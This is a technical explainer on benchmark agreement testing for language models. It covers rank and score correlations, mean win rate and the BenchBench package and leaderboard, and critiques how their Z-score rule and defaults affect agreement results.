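# BenchBench and Benchmark Agreement Testing for Language Models

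## What benchmark agreement testing is and how agreement is calculated

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run models on the tasks and can then rank them by score. MMLU tests general and specialised knowledge with multiple-choice questions, HumanEval consists of programming problems, and EQ-Bench is meant to measure emotional intelligence. Benchmark agreement testing (BAT) evaluates benchmarks by comparing the scores or ranks that two of them give to the same models.

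*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review by a team with 29 expert reviewers, covered 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in language processing and machine learning alone. *The Measure of All Measures* describes an "abundance of benchmarks" and the lack of a systematic way to tell which are harder or which separate models more cleanly. Nobody has an independent measurement of, say, a model's reasoning ability against which to check a new reasoning benchmark, so builders compare it with benchmarks that people already trust. According to Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, this is the most common way to assess whether a benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures what its builders intend. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark2*, check agreement with peer benchmarks but also measure how well a benchmark tells models apart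 and how often a weaker model passes a question that a stronger model from the same family fails.

Benchmark agreement testing examines a target benchmark, often a new one, by comparing it with a reference benchmark, which is an established benchmark or a combination of several. The agreement score is the correlation between the two across the models that have results on both. It ranges from 1 (full agreement) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (full reversal).

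### What the test is for

Researchers usually test benchmark agreement to show that a new benchmark measures what trusted ones measure. High agreement then counts as what psychologists call convergent validity. The September 2024 revision of the Perlitz paper, *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), gives the example of TreeEval. Li, Lan and Yang validated their evaluation method by comparing its results with those of AlpacaEval, an established test of how well models follow instructions. The comparison used six models with 7, 13 or 33 billion parameters.

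Agreement can also justify replacing a benchmark with a smaller one. Running HELM, a broad suite of evaluations from Stanford, on a single model takes more than 4,000 hours of GPU time or costs more than $10,000 in access fees, according to figures from HELM's creators cited in *tinyBenchmarks*. If a reduced version (the target) ranks models as the full benchmark (the reference) does, most users can run the reduced version. In *Can Small and Synthetic Benchmarks Drive Modeling Innovation?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) cut the training set of SQuAD, a popular question-answering dataset, to 20,000 examples. The reduced version still ranked 20 question-answering methods much as the original did.

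Benchmark builders sometimes hope for low agreement, because it is harder to claim that a benchmark measures something new if it ranks models just as existing ones do. Waldis and colleagues, including Perlitz, built Holmes, a benchmark of linguistic competence, and compared it with established benchmarks. According to Perlitz and colleagues, the low agreement served as evidence that Holmes captures something different, which psychologists call discriminant validity. This evidence is limited, because a benchmark whose rankings are mostly noise will also disagree with other benchmarks.

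### Kendall's tau and Pearson correlation

Most agreement scores are one of two correlations, or a close relative of them. Kendall's tau works on ranks and takes the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if both benchmarks place the same model ahead, and discordant if they place different models ahead. Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If no models tie, then

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

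where C is the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant ones. Tau is therefore the share of pairs that the benchmarks order alike minus the share that they order oppositely.

Pearson correlation works on the scores themselves:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the score of model i on the target, yᵢ is its score on the reference, and x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. The numerator grows when models that are far above average on one benchmark are also far above average on the other. The denominator rescales the result to between −1 and 1. The result is 1 only if plotting one set of scores against the other gives a straight rising line.

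An invented example shows how the two behave. Five models, A to E, have scores on a reference benchmark, and the table gives three sets of scores they might get on a target benchmark.

| Model | Reference | Target: same order | Target: B and C swapped | Target: A far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 62 | 62 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 51 | 50 | 13 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 51 | 12 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 40 | 11 |
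| E | 50 | 32 | 32 | 10 |
| **Kendall's tau** | | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Pearson correlation** | | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Five models make ten pairs: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE. When the target keeps the reference's order, all ten are concordant and tau is (10 − 0)/10 = 1. If the target swaps B and C, which are neighbours in the ranking, only the pair BC changes. Nine pairs are then concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Reversing one pair lowers tau by 0.2 because the concordant count falls by one and the discordant count rises by one.

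Tau doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. In the swapped column, B and C are one point apart, which could easily be due to chance, but the swap lowers tau as much as it would if they were ten points apart. Tau also doesn't depend on where in the ranking a swap happens. Swapping D and E at the bottom lowers it by 0.2, the same as swapping A and B at the top, though people who use a leaderboard to choose a model care mostly about the top.

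The swap lowers Pearson correlation only from 0.98 to 0.97, because Pearson correlation depends on the relative spacing of the scores rather than directly on their order. In the last column, the order matches the reference, so tau is 1, but Pearson correlation drops to 0.73 because A is far ahead and the other four are close together. One unusual model can raise or lower Pearson correlation substantially.

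Neither measure depends on how hard the benchmark is, so subtracting 5 points from every model's target score would not change either one. The measures also don't depend on what the questions are about, so two benchmarks on quite different subjects can have an agreement score of 1.

Some researchers prefer Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson formula applied to ranks instead of scores. For the swap of B and C it gives 0.9, where tau gives 0.8 and Pearson 0.97. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which correlation was used. The effect of a swap on tau also depends on the number of models. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers tau by only about 0.01.

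### Earlier studies of agreement

Researchers compared benchmarks this way before large language models became dominant. Those earlier studies compared modelling approaches (recipes for building and training a system) and trained each one separately on every dataset. Researchers now usually test the same trained model on both benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the field had needed to focus for so long on SQuAD, a benchmark in which systems pick out the words in a passage that answer a question. They ran 20 approaches introduced between 2016 and 2020 on 32 question-answering benchmarks. Half of the approaches used pre-training on general text. They called the correlation between the results on two benchmarks "concurrence" and calculated it with both Pearson correlation and Kendall's tau.

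Many of the benchmarks with human-written questions ranked the approaches much as SQuAD did, and so did some fill-in-the-blank benchmarks, such as the Children's Book Test. The bAbI tasks, a set of short computer-generated puzzles, did not, because approaches tended to score either nearly perfectly or near chance on them, which left little difference to rank. DROP, whose writers had to come up with questions that an existing SQuAD system answered incorrectly, agreed less with SQuAD overall but agreed closely when the older approaches and the pre-trained ones were considered separately.

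Liu and colleagues then built artificial benchmarks to see how little a benchmark needs in order to agree with SQuAD. One had passages of randomly chosen words, with questions that a system could answer by matching similar words. It agreed well with SQuAD on the approaches without pre-training but poorly on the pre-trained ones, whose training on English didn't help with random words. Another benchmark, which combined facts from the Wikidata database in phrases like "Mae Jemison profession astronaut", agreed with SQuAD on both groups. So a benchmark can reproduce SQuAD's ranking without resembling SQuAD, and how well the two agree can depend on which models one compares.

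In an earlier version of their study, Liu and colleagues wrote that reproducing SQuAD's ranking is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a benchmark to have driven the same progress. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the conference version published two years later, concludes more broadly that improvements in question answering hold across benchmarks, despite the attention that a few benchmarks received. Perlitz and colleagues go too far when they summarise the study as concluding that the field needs no more question-answering datasets. Liu and colleagues asked whether anyone had needed to build SQuAD, given that the Children's Book Test already existed, but they left the question open.

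Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, found the opposite for a different skill, compositional generalisation, which is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. They used four datasets, two generated by rules and two with human-written questions. In one of them, SCAN, a system must turn commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. They divided the datasets into training and test data in 18 ways. Some divisions test on longer sentences than the training data contains, and others on unfamiliar sentence patterns. They ranked six modelling approaches on each division and calculated Kendall's tau for all 153 pairs of rankings.

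The average was 0.22, and only 10 pairs reached 0.7, the level that Sun and colleagues counted as high. The rankings were unstable even within SCAN. On the division that tests new uses of the word "jump", the pre-trained model T5 got 95% right, while none of the other five approaches reached 1%. On the division that tests longer commands, T5 scored 14.1%, slightly below the 15.3% scored by a much simpler network without pre-training.

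Random variation explains part of this. When Sun and colleagues retrained the approaches with different random seeds and compared a division with itself, the average tau was 0.76 rather than 1. Six approaches also make only 15 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.13. But 0.22 is far below 0.76, so they looked for other causes. Differences in difficulty did not explain the gap, since average scores had almost no relationship with agreement. The origin of the data mattered more. The average tau was 0.54 between human-written datasets, 0.22 between rule-generated ones, and 0.19 between one of each.

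Benchmarks that test the same kind of compositionality can agree poorly, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a benchmark by its label. Pairs that used the same data but tested different kinds of compositionality agreed slightly better (0.38) than pairs that tested the same kind on different data (0.32). When all four datasets tested generalisation to longer examples, agreement averaged only 0.16. Sun and colleagues concluded that the field needs clearer definitions of compositionality and more thorough evaluation of its datasets.

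The two studies don't show that question-answering benchmarks are good and compositionality benchmarks bad, because their methods differed. Liu and colleagues tested every approach on examples of the same kind as its training data, whereas in most of their data splits, Sun and colleagues deliberately made the test data different from the training data. The studies also used different numbers of approaches and different cut-offs for high agreement.

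### The Perlitz paper and the name BenchBench

Yotam Perlitz and seven coauthors, most of them at IBM Research, analyzed more than 40 benchmarks. They argue that the outcome of an agreement test can depend on choices that are often overlooked, especially the models, the reference benchmark and the threshold for "high" agreement. They therefore propose a standard procedure and provide a Python package, BenchBench, and a leaderboard that ranks benchmarks by their agreement with others.

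*Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right: A Guide for LLM Benchmark Evaluation* came out on 18 July 2024. A revision on 12 September 2024 changed the title to *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree? Fixing Benchmark Evaluation with BenchBench*. In 2025, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, listed the paper as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*.

The NeurIPS listing names no track, but the paper was probably a workshop paper. Its listing number is six away from that of *The Measure of All Measures*, a contributed talk at the NeurIPS workshop *Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle* (2025) on 7 December 2025. The LLM-eval workshop (2025), as it was called for short, took papers of up to four pages and was non-archival, so authors could publish the same work elsewhere. Perlitz also presented the paper that week in Copenhagen, at a non-archival benchmarking workshop of EurIPS (2025).

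Two unrelated projects share the name BenchBench. The Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems released one, a Python package, in April 2024. It examines benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, measuring how diverse the tasks are and how easily irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models, upset the ranking. The other, *BenchBench: Benchmarking Automated Benchmark Generation* (Zheng and colleagues, March 2026), is about generating benchmarks automatically.

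## How the choice of reference and models changes the result

To find out how much an agreement score depends on the choices behind it, Perlitz and his coauthors gathered results for more than 200 models. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* gives the number of benchmarks as over 50 in its abstract and over 40 in its description of the data. It gives January 2024 as the cut-off for the results, although the list includes Arena-Hard, whose developers announced it that April. The team compared two benchmarks only if at least five models had results on both. They left out HELM because it shared too few models with the other benchmarks. The correlations are based on models of that period, and current models may well give different ones.

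### The reference benchmark

Several existing benchmarks could reasonably serve as the reference for testing a new general-purpose benchmark. The team compared seven candidates with each other, using 20 randomly sampled models for each comparison. In Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), people vote for the better of two answers. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade answers in short conversations. AGIEval draws on exams written for people, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard averages six tests, including MMLU, which was also a candidate on its own. The seventh candidate was version 2 of AlpacaEval.

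The table gives each benchmark's lowest and highest Kendall's tau with the other six. The last column averages all six values.

| Benchmark | Lowest tau | Highest tau | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 0.66 (Arena) | 0.83 (BBH) | 0.75 |
| AlpacaEval v2 | 0.57 (MT-Bench) | 0.82 (Arena) | 0.68 |
| BBH | 0.63 (AlpacaEval) | 0.83 (AGIEval) | 0.73 |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 0.36 (Arena) | 0.81 (MMLU) | 0.65 |
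| Chatbot Arena | 0.36 (Hugging Face) | 0.87 (MT-Bench) | 0.70 |
| MMLU | 0.75 (AlpacaEval, MT-Bench) | 0.81 (AGIEval, Hugging Face) | 0.78 |
| MT-Bench | 0.57 (AlpacaEval) | 0.87 (Arena) | 0.72 |

Researchers regard Arena and MT-Bench as measuring similar abilities, yet AlpacaEval has a tau of 0.82 with Arena and 0.57 with MT-Bench. By the cut-off of 0.7 that Sun and colleagues used, AlpacaEval would pass against Arena and MMLU and fail against the other four. Arena's tau ranges from 0.87 with MT-Bench to 0.36 with the Hugging Face leaderboard. MMLU's tau varies least, but part of its agreement with the leaderboard is automatic, because the leaderboard includes MMLU.

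The references are not the only source of this spread. The comparisons almost certainly used different models too, probably because each pair of benchmarks has different models in common. A tau of 0.87 means that Arena and MT-Bench order 6.5% of the model pairs differently, and a tau of 0.82 means that Arena and AlpacaEval order 9% differently. If every comparison had used the same 20 models, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval could differ on at most 15.5% of the pairs, so their tau would be at least 0.69, ties aside, but the reported value is 0.57. It's therefore unclear how much the scores would vary if only the reference changed.

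A comparison from cybersecurity avoids this problem because it used the same ten models on both benchmarks. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test whether models can score software vulnerabilities and work out who was behind an attack. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the tau between their rankings was only 0.29 for vulnerability scoring and 0.24 for attribution (using tau-b, which adjusts for ties). In vulnerability scoring, a model's rank differed by up to five places between the benchmarks. The benchmarks use different rules for extracting answers, handling attackers' aliases and awarding points, which may explain some of the disagreement.

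### Combining references by mean win rate

Perlitz and his coauthors recommend combining all the benchmarks that suit the purpose of the test into one aggregate reference. To validate a cheaper version of a general benchmark, for example, one would combine all available general benchmarks. They argue that the aggregate is less influenced by outliers and comes closer to measuring the ability the benchmarks share.

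Benchmarks use different scales, so the team averages win rates instead of scores. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of other models that it beats there, and its mean win rate is the average over benchmarks:

MWR(m) = (1/K) Σₖ wₖ(m) / (nₖ − 1)

Here K is the number of benchmarks with a result for model m, nₖ is the number of models on benchmark k, and wₖ(m) is the number of models that m beats on that benchmark. HELM also ranks models this way.

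In this invented example, four models have results on three reference benchmarks and on a target.

| Model | Reference 1 (% correct) | Reference 2 (rating) | Reference 3 (out of 10) | Mean win rate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 1,150 | 8.9 | 0.89 | 74 |
| B | 77 | 1,190 | 7.8 | 0.67 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 1,080 | 8.2 | 0.33 | 61 |
| D | 64 | 1,020 | 6.5 | 0.11 | 55 |

Model A beats all three other models on references 1 and 3, and two of the three on reference 2, so its mean win rate is (1 + 0.67 + 1)/3 = 0.89. Each reference swaps one pair of neighbours in the target's order: C and D on reference 1, A and B on reference 2, and B and C on reference 3. The target's tau with each reference is therefore (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. But no two references swap the same pair, so the mean win rates put the models in the target's order, and the target's tau with the aggregate is 1.

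Qian and colleagues instead calculate tau between a benchmark and each of its peers in the same field, then take the mean. In the example this gives 0.67, because the peculiarities of each reference lower its correlation with the target, and averaging the correlations doesn't cancel them out. But averaging lets each correlation use whatever models the two benchmarks share, and the separate values show which peers correlate poorly with the target.

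Qian and colleagues ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks, five each in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. They call an average above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low. AIME 2024, a set of competition problems in mathematics, averaged 0.66 with its four peers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.88. That covers everything from low to high consistency. (Their main table gives the average as 0.52, but the four separate correlations range from 0.62 to 0.71, which fits 0.66.)

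Near-duplicate benchmarks are a problem for both methods. OlympiadBench and OmniMath, two of AIME's peers, have a tau of 0.99 with each other, so including both almost counts one ranking twice. An aggregate of the seven benchmarks in the earlier table would count MMLU twice, once by itself and once as part of the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Mean win rate also depends on which models are in the pool. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, give an example with two models, A and B, that score 10, 10, 10 and 12, 12, 8 on three benchmarks. B ranks first because it wins on two of the three. When a weaker model that scores 9 on every benchmark is added, A beats it on all three and B beats it on two, so A and B tie at 0.67. Adding a second model that scores 9 on every benchmark puts A ahead, though A's and B's scores haven't changed.

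In HELM, the top two models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included the weaker Cohere Medium. Developers often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths, so Perlitz and colleagues expect such reversals to be normal. Missing results can also distort the ranking. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has a mean of 0.6, but the mean rises to 0.9 if nobody reports the 0.

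Mean win rate does better against another distortion, in which a developer trains a model on some of the test's tasks to lift it to first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares several ranking rules, including a plain average of scores, on MMLU and BBH. After adjustment for how far behind each model started, mean win rate had the highest median robustness in both suites. That is some reassurance about cheating, but mean win rate still depends on which models are compared.

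### The number of models

Perlitz and his coauthors drew random sets of models and recalculated tau for each set. The standard deviation of tau approached 0.25 for the smallest sets and fell as the sets grew. Tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included. Depending on that number, a researcher might call the agreement moderate or drop one of the benchmarks as redundant.

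Much of this variation is unavoidable when there are few models. Suppose that two benchmarks are unrelated, so that one benchmark's ranking gives no information about the other's. Tau is then 0 on average, but single results scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of

√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))]

where n is the number of models. Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, reach this by counting discordant pairs one model at a time. List the models in the reference's order and go down the list. For the jth model, the number of earlier models with which it forms a discordant pair is equally likely to be 0, 1 or any other whole number up to j − 1, regardless of the models before it. That number has a variance of (j² − 1)/12. The counts are independent, so their variances add up, and the total number of discordant pairs has a variance of n(n −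 1)(2n + 5)/72. Tau equals 1 minus 4/[n(n − 1)] times that total. Multiplying the variance by the square of 4/[n(n − 1)] and taking the square root gives the formula.

For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau is about 0.41 with five models, 0.25 with ten and 0.16 with 20. With five models, 29 of the 120 possible orders give a tau of 0.4 or more, so two unrelated benchmarks would agree at least that well about a quarter of the time. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* recommends special tables for testing whether two rankings of ten or fewer items are related, because the usual normal approximation is meant for larger samples. The two cybersecurity results, 0.29 and 0.24 on ten models, are each about one standard deviation from 0, so they are hard to distinguish from no relationship.

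The formula doesn't apply directly to benchmarks that do agree. Their tau usually varies less, partly because it can't go above 1. But the formula shows why it's risky to measure agreement with only a handful of models.

Perlitz and his coauthors recommend using at least ten models, and preferably more, sampled at random from the full range of sizes, architectures and training methods. They note that this need not take much extra work, since most benchmarks already have results for more than ten models. Ten is still a low minimum, since typical confidence intervals were 0.3 to 0.5 wide with the 11 models that Qian and colleagues used.

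Those 11 models also came from only four families, with two or three sizes in each. Ten of the 55 pairs consist of a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and many of these are easy to order. For example, all 15 benchmarks rank the three Qwen3 models by size. Easy pairs raise the agreement score but provide little evidence about whether the benchmarks measure the same thing.

### How close the models are in rank

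The team compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as those ranked third to seventh. For sets of the same size, average agreement between benchmarks was lower with neighbours, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller.

The small number of models can't explain this. In a random set, every pair from the full ranking has the same chance of inclusion, so a small set makes tau noisier but on average leaves it the same as for the full ranking (again ignoring ties). A small set of neighbours contains only close pairs, whose order chance can easily reverse.

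Suppose two benchmarks measure the same ability, and chance shifts each model's score on each benchmark with a standard deviation of one point. If two models' true scores are one point apart, each benchmark has a 76% chance of ordering them correctly. The benchmarks then agree on the pair only 64% of the time, including when both are wrong, so the average tau for such pairs is 0.27. If the models are four points apart, the benchmarks agree more than 99% of the time.

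Perlitz and colleagues found something similar within HELM in 2023. When they redrew the test questions at random, neighboring models in the ranking often swapped places, even with as many questions as the full benchmark. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to keep the average rate of swaps below 5%.

Models' scores can also be close together because a benchmark is too easy for them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), all the models scored between 90% and 95% on the chat category, which correlated relatively weakly with other benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 language models that judge other models' answers. Their scores spanned 13.5 percentage points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench, so a small difference on MT-Bench could move a judge several places. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench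 and 19th on JudgeBench. Close scores only partly explain this difference, since the MT-Bench test concerned people's preferences and JudgeBench concerns objective correctness.

Perlitz and his coauthors compared how Arena ranks its top 15, top 10 and top 5 models with how BBH, MMLU and AlpacaEval rank the same models. They found that benchmarks can agree well over a wide range of models and still agree poorly on the leading few. They write that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

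The results by tier are less clear, with an average tau of just under 0.5 among the bottom models, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. Even the bottom tier's figure is lower than 20 of the 21 correlations between benchmarks in the earlier comparison. Scores in the bottom tier were more spread out, which fits the explanation that models are easier to order when their scores are further apart. But the spread of scores did not explain the difference between the middle and the top. The team therefore warns against strong conclusions, such as a rule that agreement tests should exclude older models.

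### Agreement among the best models

Perlitz and his coauthors recommend reporting agreement at several granularities, for example for sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, and averaging over many such sets if there are enough models. A single score from a random sample of models mostly shows whether two benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones, which is of limited use to someone choosing only among the best.

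Only ten of the 190 pairs among 20 models lie within the top five. If two benchmarks ranked the top five in exactly opposite orders but agreed on every other pair, tau would still be 0.89.

Averages over neighbouring models from the whole ranking are more relevant, but they don't fully solve the problem, because agreement differs from tier to tier. Someone choosing among the best models needs the result for those models. The top five form only ten pairs, and adding weaker models to the test doesn't make those pairs less noisy. It would be more useful to check whether several benchmarks favour the same candidate, and by how much.

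Researchers still run into this problem. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on dialogue games in 30 languages. The games include describing a word without using forbidden terms and negotiating how to divide a set of items. In August 2026 they reported how the English ranking of five of the models compared with the rankings on four established benchmarks. The last column below gives the probability that a random order of five models would agree at least as well.

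| Reference | What it tests | Tau | Discordant pairs (of 10) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | People's preferences | 0.60 | 2 | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.40 | 3 | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 0.20 | 4 | 41% |
| BrowseComp | Finding information online | 0.00 | 5 | 59% |

Hakimov and colleagues call these values "descriptive rather than significant" because there are only five models. They also caution that the reference scores come from the models' vendors, who used different procedures. Still, they say the decline from 0.60 to 0.00 is what they would expect if their games measure something existing benchmarks miss.

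The evidence for that is weak, since each step down the table comes from a single pair of models. On BrowseComp, the top three models scored between 82.7% and 83.7%. If GPT-5.4, the lowest of the three, had scored just over one point more, tau would have been 0.40 instead of 0. One unusual model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, also has a large effect. It came third in the English games but 91st on LMArena, and Hakimov and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to it. Without Nemotron, tau with GPQA Diamond would rise from 0.40 to 0.67, while tau with BrowseComp would stay at 0.

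## How BenchBench decides whether benchmarks agree

A tau of 0.60, like the one Hakimov and colleagues found with LMArena, means little without a standard for high agreement. Researchers usually choose a fixed cut-off, but their cut-offs differ. According to *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Liu and colleagues set theirs at 0.8 for both rank and score correlations. Sun and colleagues used only rank correlation and set theirs at 0.7. A tau of 0.75 would therefore count as high agreement for Sun and colleagues but not for Liu and colleagues.

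### Why tau and Pearson correlation need different cut-offs

Perlitz and his coauthors calculated both Kendall's tau and Pearson correlation for many pairs of benchmarks and sets of models, then fitted a straight line to the results:

Pearson = 0.86 × tau + 0.21

The line accounts for 85% of the variation in the Pearson correlations (r² = 0.85). On this line, a tau of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81, and a tau of 0.8 to about 0.90. A cut-off of 0.8 is therefore much stricter for tau than for Pearson. A typical pair of benchmarks with a tau of 0.75 has a Pearson correlation of about 0.86, so it would pass Liu and colleagues' Pearson test but fail their tau test.

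Perlitz and his coauthors describe the gap between the Pearson correlation (r) and Kendall's tau as a consistent difference of about 0.2, but on their own line it shrinks from 0.18 at a tau of 0.2 to 0.10 at a tau of 0.8. Some gap is expected mathematically. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(r), so an r of 0.8 gives a tau of only 0.59.

The line describes typical pairs and is unreliable for converting a single result. For a tau of 1, it gives an impossible Pearson correlation of 1.07, and the actual correlation can be well below 1 if one model scores far ahead of the rest.

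### The Z-score rule

Instead of a fixed cut-off, Perlitz and his coauthors propose to judge a benchmark's agreement score by comparison with the scores of other benchmarks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate how well various other benchmarks agree with the chosen reference, which should preferably be an aggregate.
2. Calculate the target's Z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ. Here x is the target's agreement score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the other benchmarks' agreement scores.
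3. If z is above −1, conclude that the target agrees with the reference. Otherwise, conclude that it doesn't.

The rule amounts to a cut-off at μ − σ, which depends on the other benchmarks. This made-up example applies the rule to three pools of five benchmarks each.

| | Mixed pool | Weak pool | Close pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other benchmarks' tau | 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 |
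| Mean | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| Cut-off | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.916 |
| Target's tau | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Target's Z-score | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Result | Agrees | Agrees | Doesn't agree |

In the mixed pool, the target passes with a tau of 0.58, which would fail either fixed cut-off. In the weak pool, a target with almost no relationship to the reference also passes. In the close pool, a target with a tau of 0.90 fails because the others had slightly higher taus.

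The argument for a relative standard is that what counts as "high" agreement depends on the models being compared and the correlation measure. Benchmarks agree less on models that are close in rank, so a tau of 0.5 might be poor for 20 varied models but good for five closely ranked ones. If closeness lowers every benchmark's tau by about the same amount, the Z-scores barely change. Similarly, if all pairs lay exactly on the fitted line, a benchmark would have the same Z-score with Pearson correlation as with tau, because shifting and stretching a scale doesn't affect Z-scores. Perlitz and his coauthors add that the standard stays up to date as people add benchmarks to the pool.

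However, the rule is lenient. If agreement scores are normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks have a Z-score above −1 and pass. The figure varies with the distribution, but in a large pool at most half of the benchmarks can be one standard deviation or more below the mean. Most would therefore usually pass even if they all agreed poorly with the reference, as in the weak pool. Those benchmarks might be good but tested on very similar models, or they might have little to do with the reference. The Z-score is the same either way, so readers also need the correlation itself.

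One bad benchmark can also change the result for the others. Adding a sixth benchmark with a tau of 0.05 to the mixed pool would lower the mean to 0.55 and raise the standard deviation to 0.24, which would lower the cut-off from 0.55 to 0.31. A target with a tau of 0.35 would then pass, though it would have clearly failed before and neither the target nor the reference has changed.

Perlitz and his coauthors don't justify setting the cut-off at −1 rather than, say, −0.5 or −2. They replaced a fixed cut-off for correlations with one for Z-scores that is about as arbitrary. The Z-score is more useful for showing where a benchmark stands relative to other benchmarks than for deciding whether it agrees with the reference.

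### How much the recommendations reduce variation

The team tested its recommendations by repeating agreement tests and measuring how much the results varied. The table gives the standard deviation without the recommendations, with each one alone, and with all three. The last column is calculated from the rounded standard deviations.

| Recommendations applied | Standard deviation | Reduction in the paper | Recalculated reduction |
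|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | | |
| Aggregate reference | 0.23 | 30% | 26% |
| Choice of metric | 0.23 | 30% | 26% |
| Choice of models | 0.20 | 35% | 35% |
| All three | 0.10 | 67% | 68% |

Rounding doesn't explain the difference between 26% and 30%, since even the most favourable unrounded values would give less than 29%. These figures are reductions in the standard deviation, although the paper calls them reductions in "variance". Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so following all three recommendations reduces it by about 90%.

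The effect of the metric is puzzling because the main text doesn't explain what the team changed to get it. If half the original tests had used tau and half Pearson correlation, with a constant gap of 0.2 between them, switching to one metric would have lowered the standard deviation only from 0.31 to about 0.29.

Still, the fall in standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.10 is large, so two researchers who follow the recommendations are much more likely to get similar results. Their results could differ noticeably, though, because a benchmark with an average tau of 0.65 would often come out at 0.55 or 0.75.

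The experiment measured only how much the results varied, and more consistent results aren't necessarily more valid. If every researcher used MMLU as the reference, the choice of reference would no longer cause any variation, but MMLU would still be a poor reference for a test of emotional intelligence. An aggregate can also give steady results while its benchmarks share a flaw, such as a bias toward long answers. To test validity, the team would have needed some pairs of benchmarks known to measure the same ability and others known to measure different ones, and then checked whether the recommendations help distinguish the two kinds of pairs.

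### The package and the leaderboard

BenchBench is a Python package that implements the recommendations and includes results from many benchmarks, which users would otherwise have to collect by hand. The user chooses the reference benchmarks and other settings. BenchBench then suggests models to run on the target benchmark, the user enters the models' scores, and the package produces a report. According to the paper, the report covers several granularities by default. Users can also add their results to the pool used for later tests.

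The leaderboard offers a simpler version in a web browser. It ranks benchmarks by their Z-scores, labeled BenchBench Scores. In the paper's example, the team compared random sets of 20 models, but the January 2025 code of IBM's *BenchBench Leaderboard* has different defaults.

| Setting | Paper's recommendation | Leaderboard's default |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Aggregate of all suitable benchmarks | Aggregate of eight general benchmarks |
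| Correlation | No single choice | Kendall's tau |
| Number of models | At least 10 | 8 |
| Selection of models | Random, from the full range | Random |
| Granularity | Several, such as 5, 10 and 20 models | One |
| Repeats | No fixed number | 3 |
| Result | Agreement if the Z-score is above −1 | Z-score without a verdict |

The eight benchmarks are Chatbot Arena, version 2 of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, OpenCompass Academic, a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, LiveBench, WildBench, HELM Classic and HELM Lite. Users can change this list, switch to Pearson correlation, and set the number of models from 3 to 15. They can also select the best models or a group of neighbouring models instead of a random set.

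Eight models is fewer than the minimum of ten that the team recommends. For two unrelated rankings, tau has a standard deviation of 0.29 with eight models, compared with 0.25 with ten. Repeating the test three times helps somewhat, but the three sets can share many of the same models, so the results aren't independent. IBM's change log has an entry for lowering the number of repeats, but no reason is given.

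Another random draw might change the order of the table, but a visitor might not notice, because the program saves the results for each combination of settings and shows them again the next time. The code also removes the column with the number of models behind each correlation. It keeps the correlation and its p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce a correlation that strong. The correlation and p-value help identify a benchmark that has a respectable Z-score only because the whole pool agrees poorly. For a single test with eight models, tau has to reach 0.64 before the two-sided p-value falls below 0.05.

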